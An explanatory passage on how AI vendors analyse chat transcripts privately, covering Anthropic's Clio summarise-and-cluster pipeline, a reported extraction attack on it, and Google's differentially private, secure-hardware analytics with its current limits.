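A vendor that can't train on conversations can still count what happens in them. Anthropic's tool Clio has a model summarise each chat without personal details, groups similar summaries and drops the small groups. Another model checks the descriptions of the remaining groups for private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) found that an attacker could still extract private information from Clio's output. Removing personal details and small groups makes a leak less likely but doesn't set a mathematical limit on what one person's chat can reveal.

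Google's version does set a formal privacy guarantee, measured by ε. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small Gemma model sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic inside secure hardware. Only totals with added noise leave the hardware. For now the guarantee covers each upload separately, so a person who uploads every week has weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. The system also doesn't yet protect against side channels, the outside signs that can reveal what a secure processor is doing.

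Totals help a vendor decide what to fix. They might show that an agent often fails at merging spreadsheets, but they contain no examples of a good merge. The vendor still has to pay experts for examples or generate practice tasks, as Cursor does.
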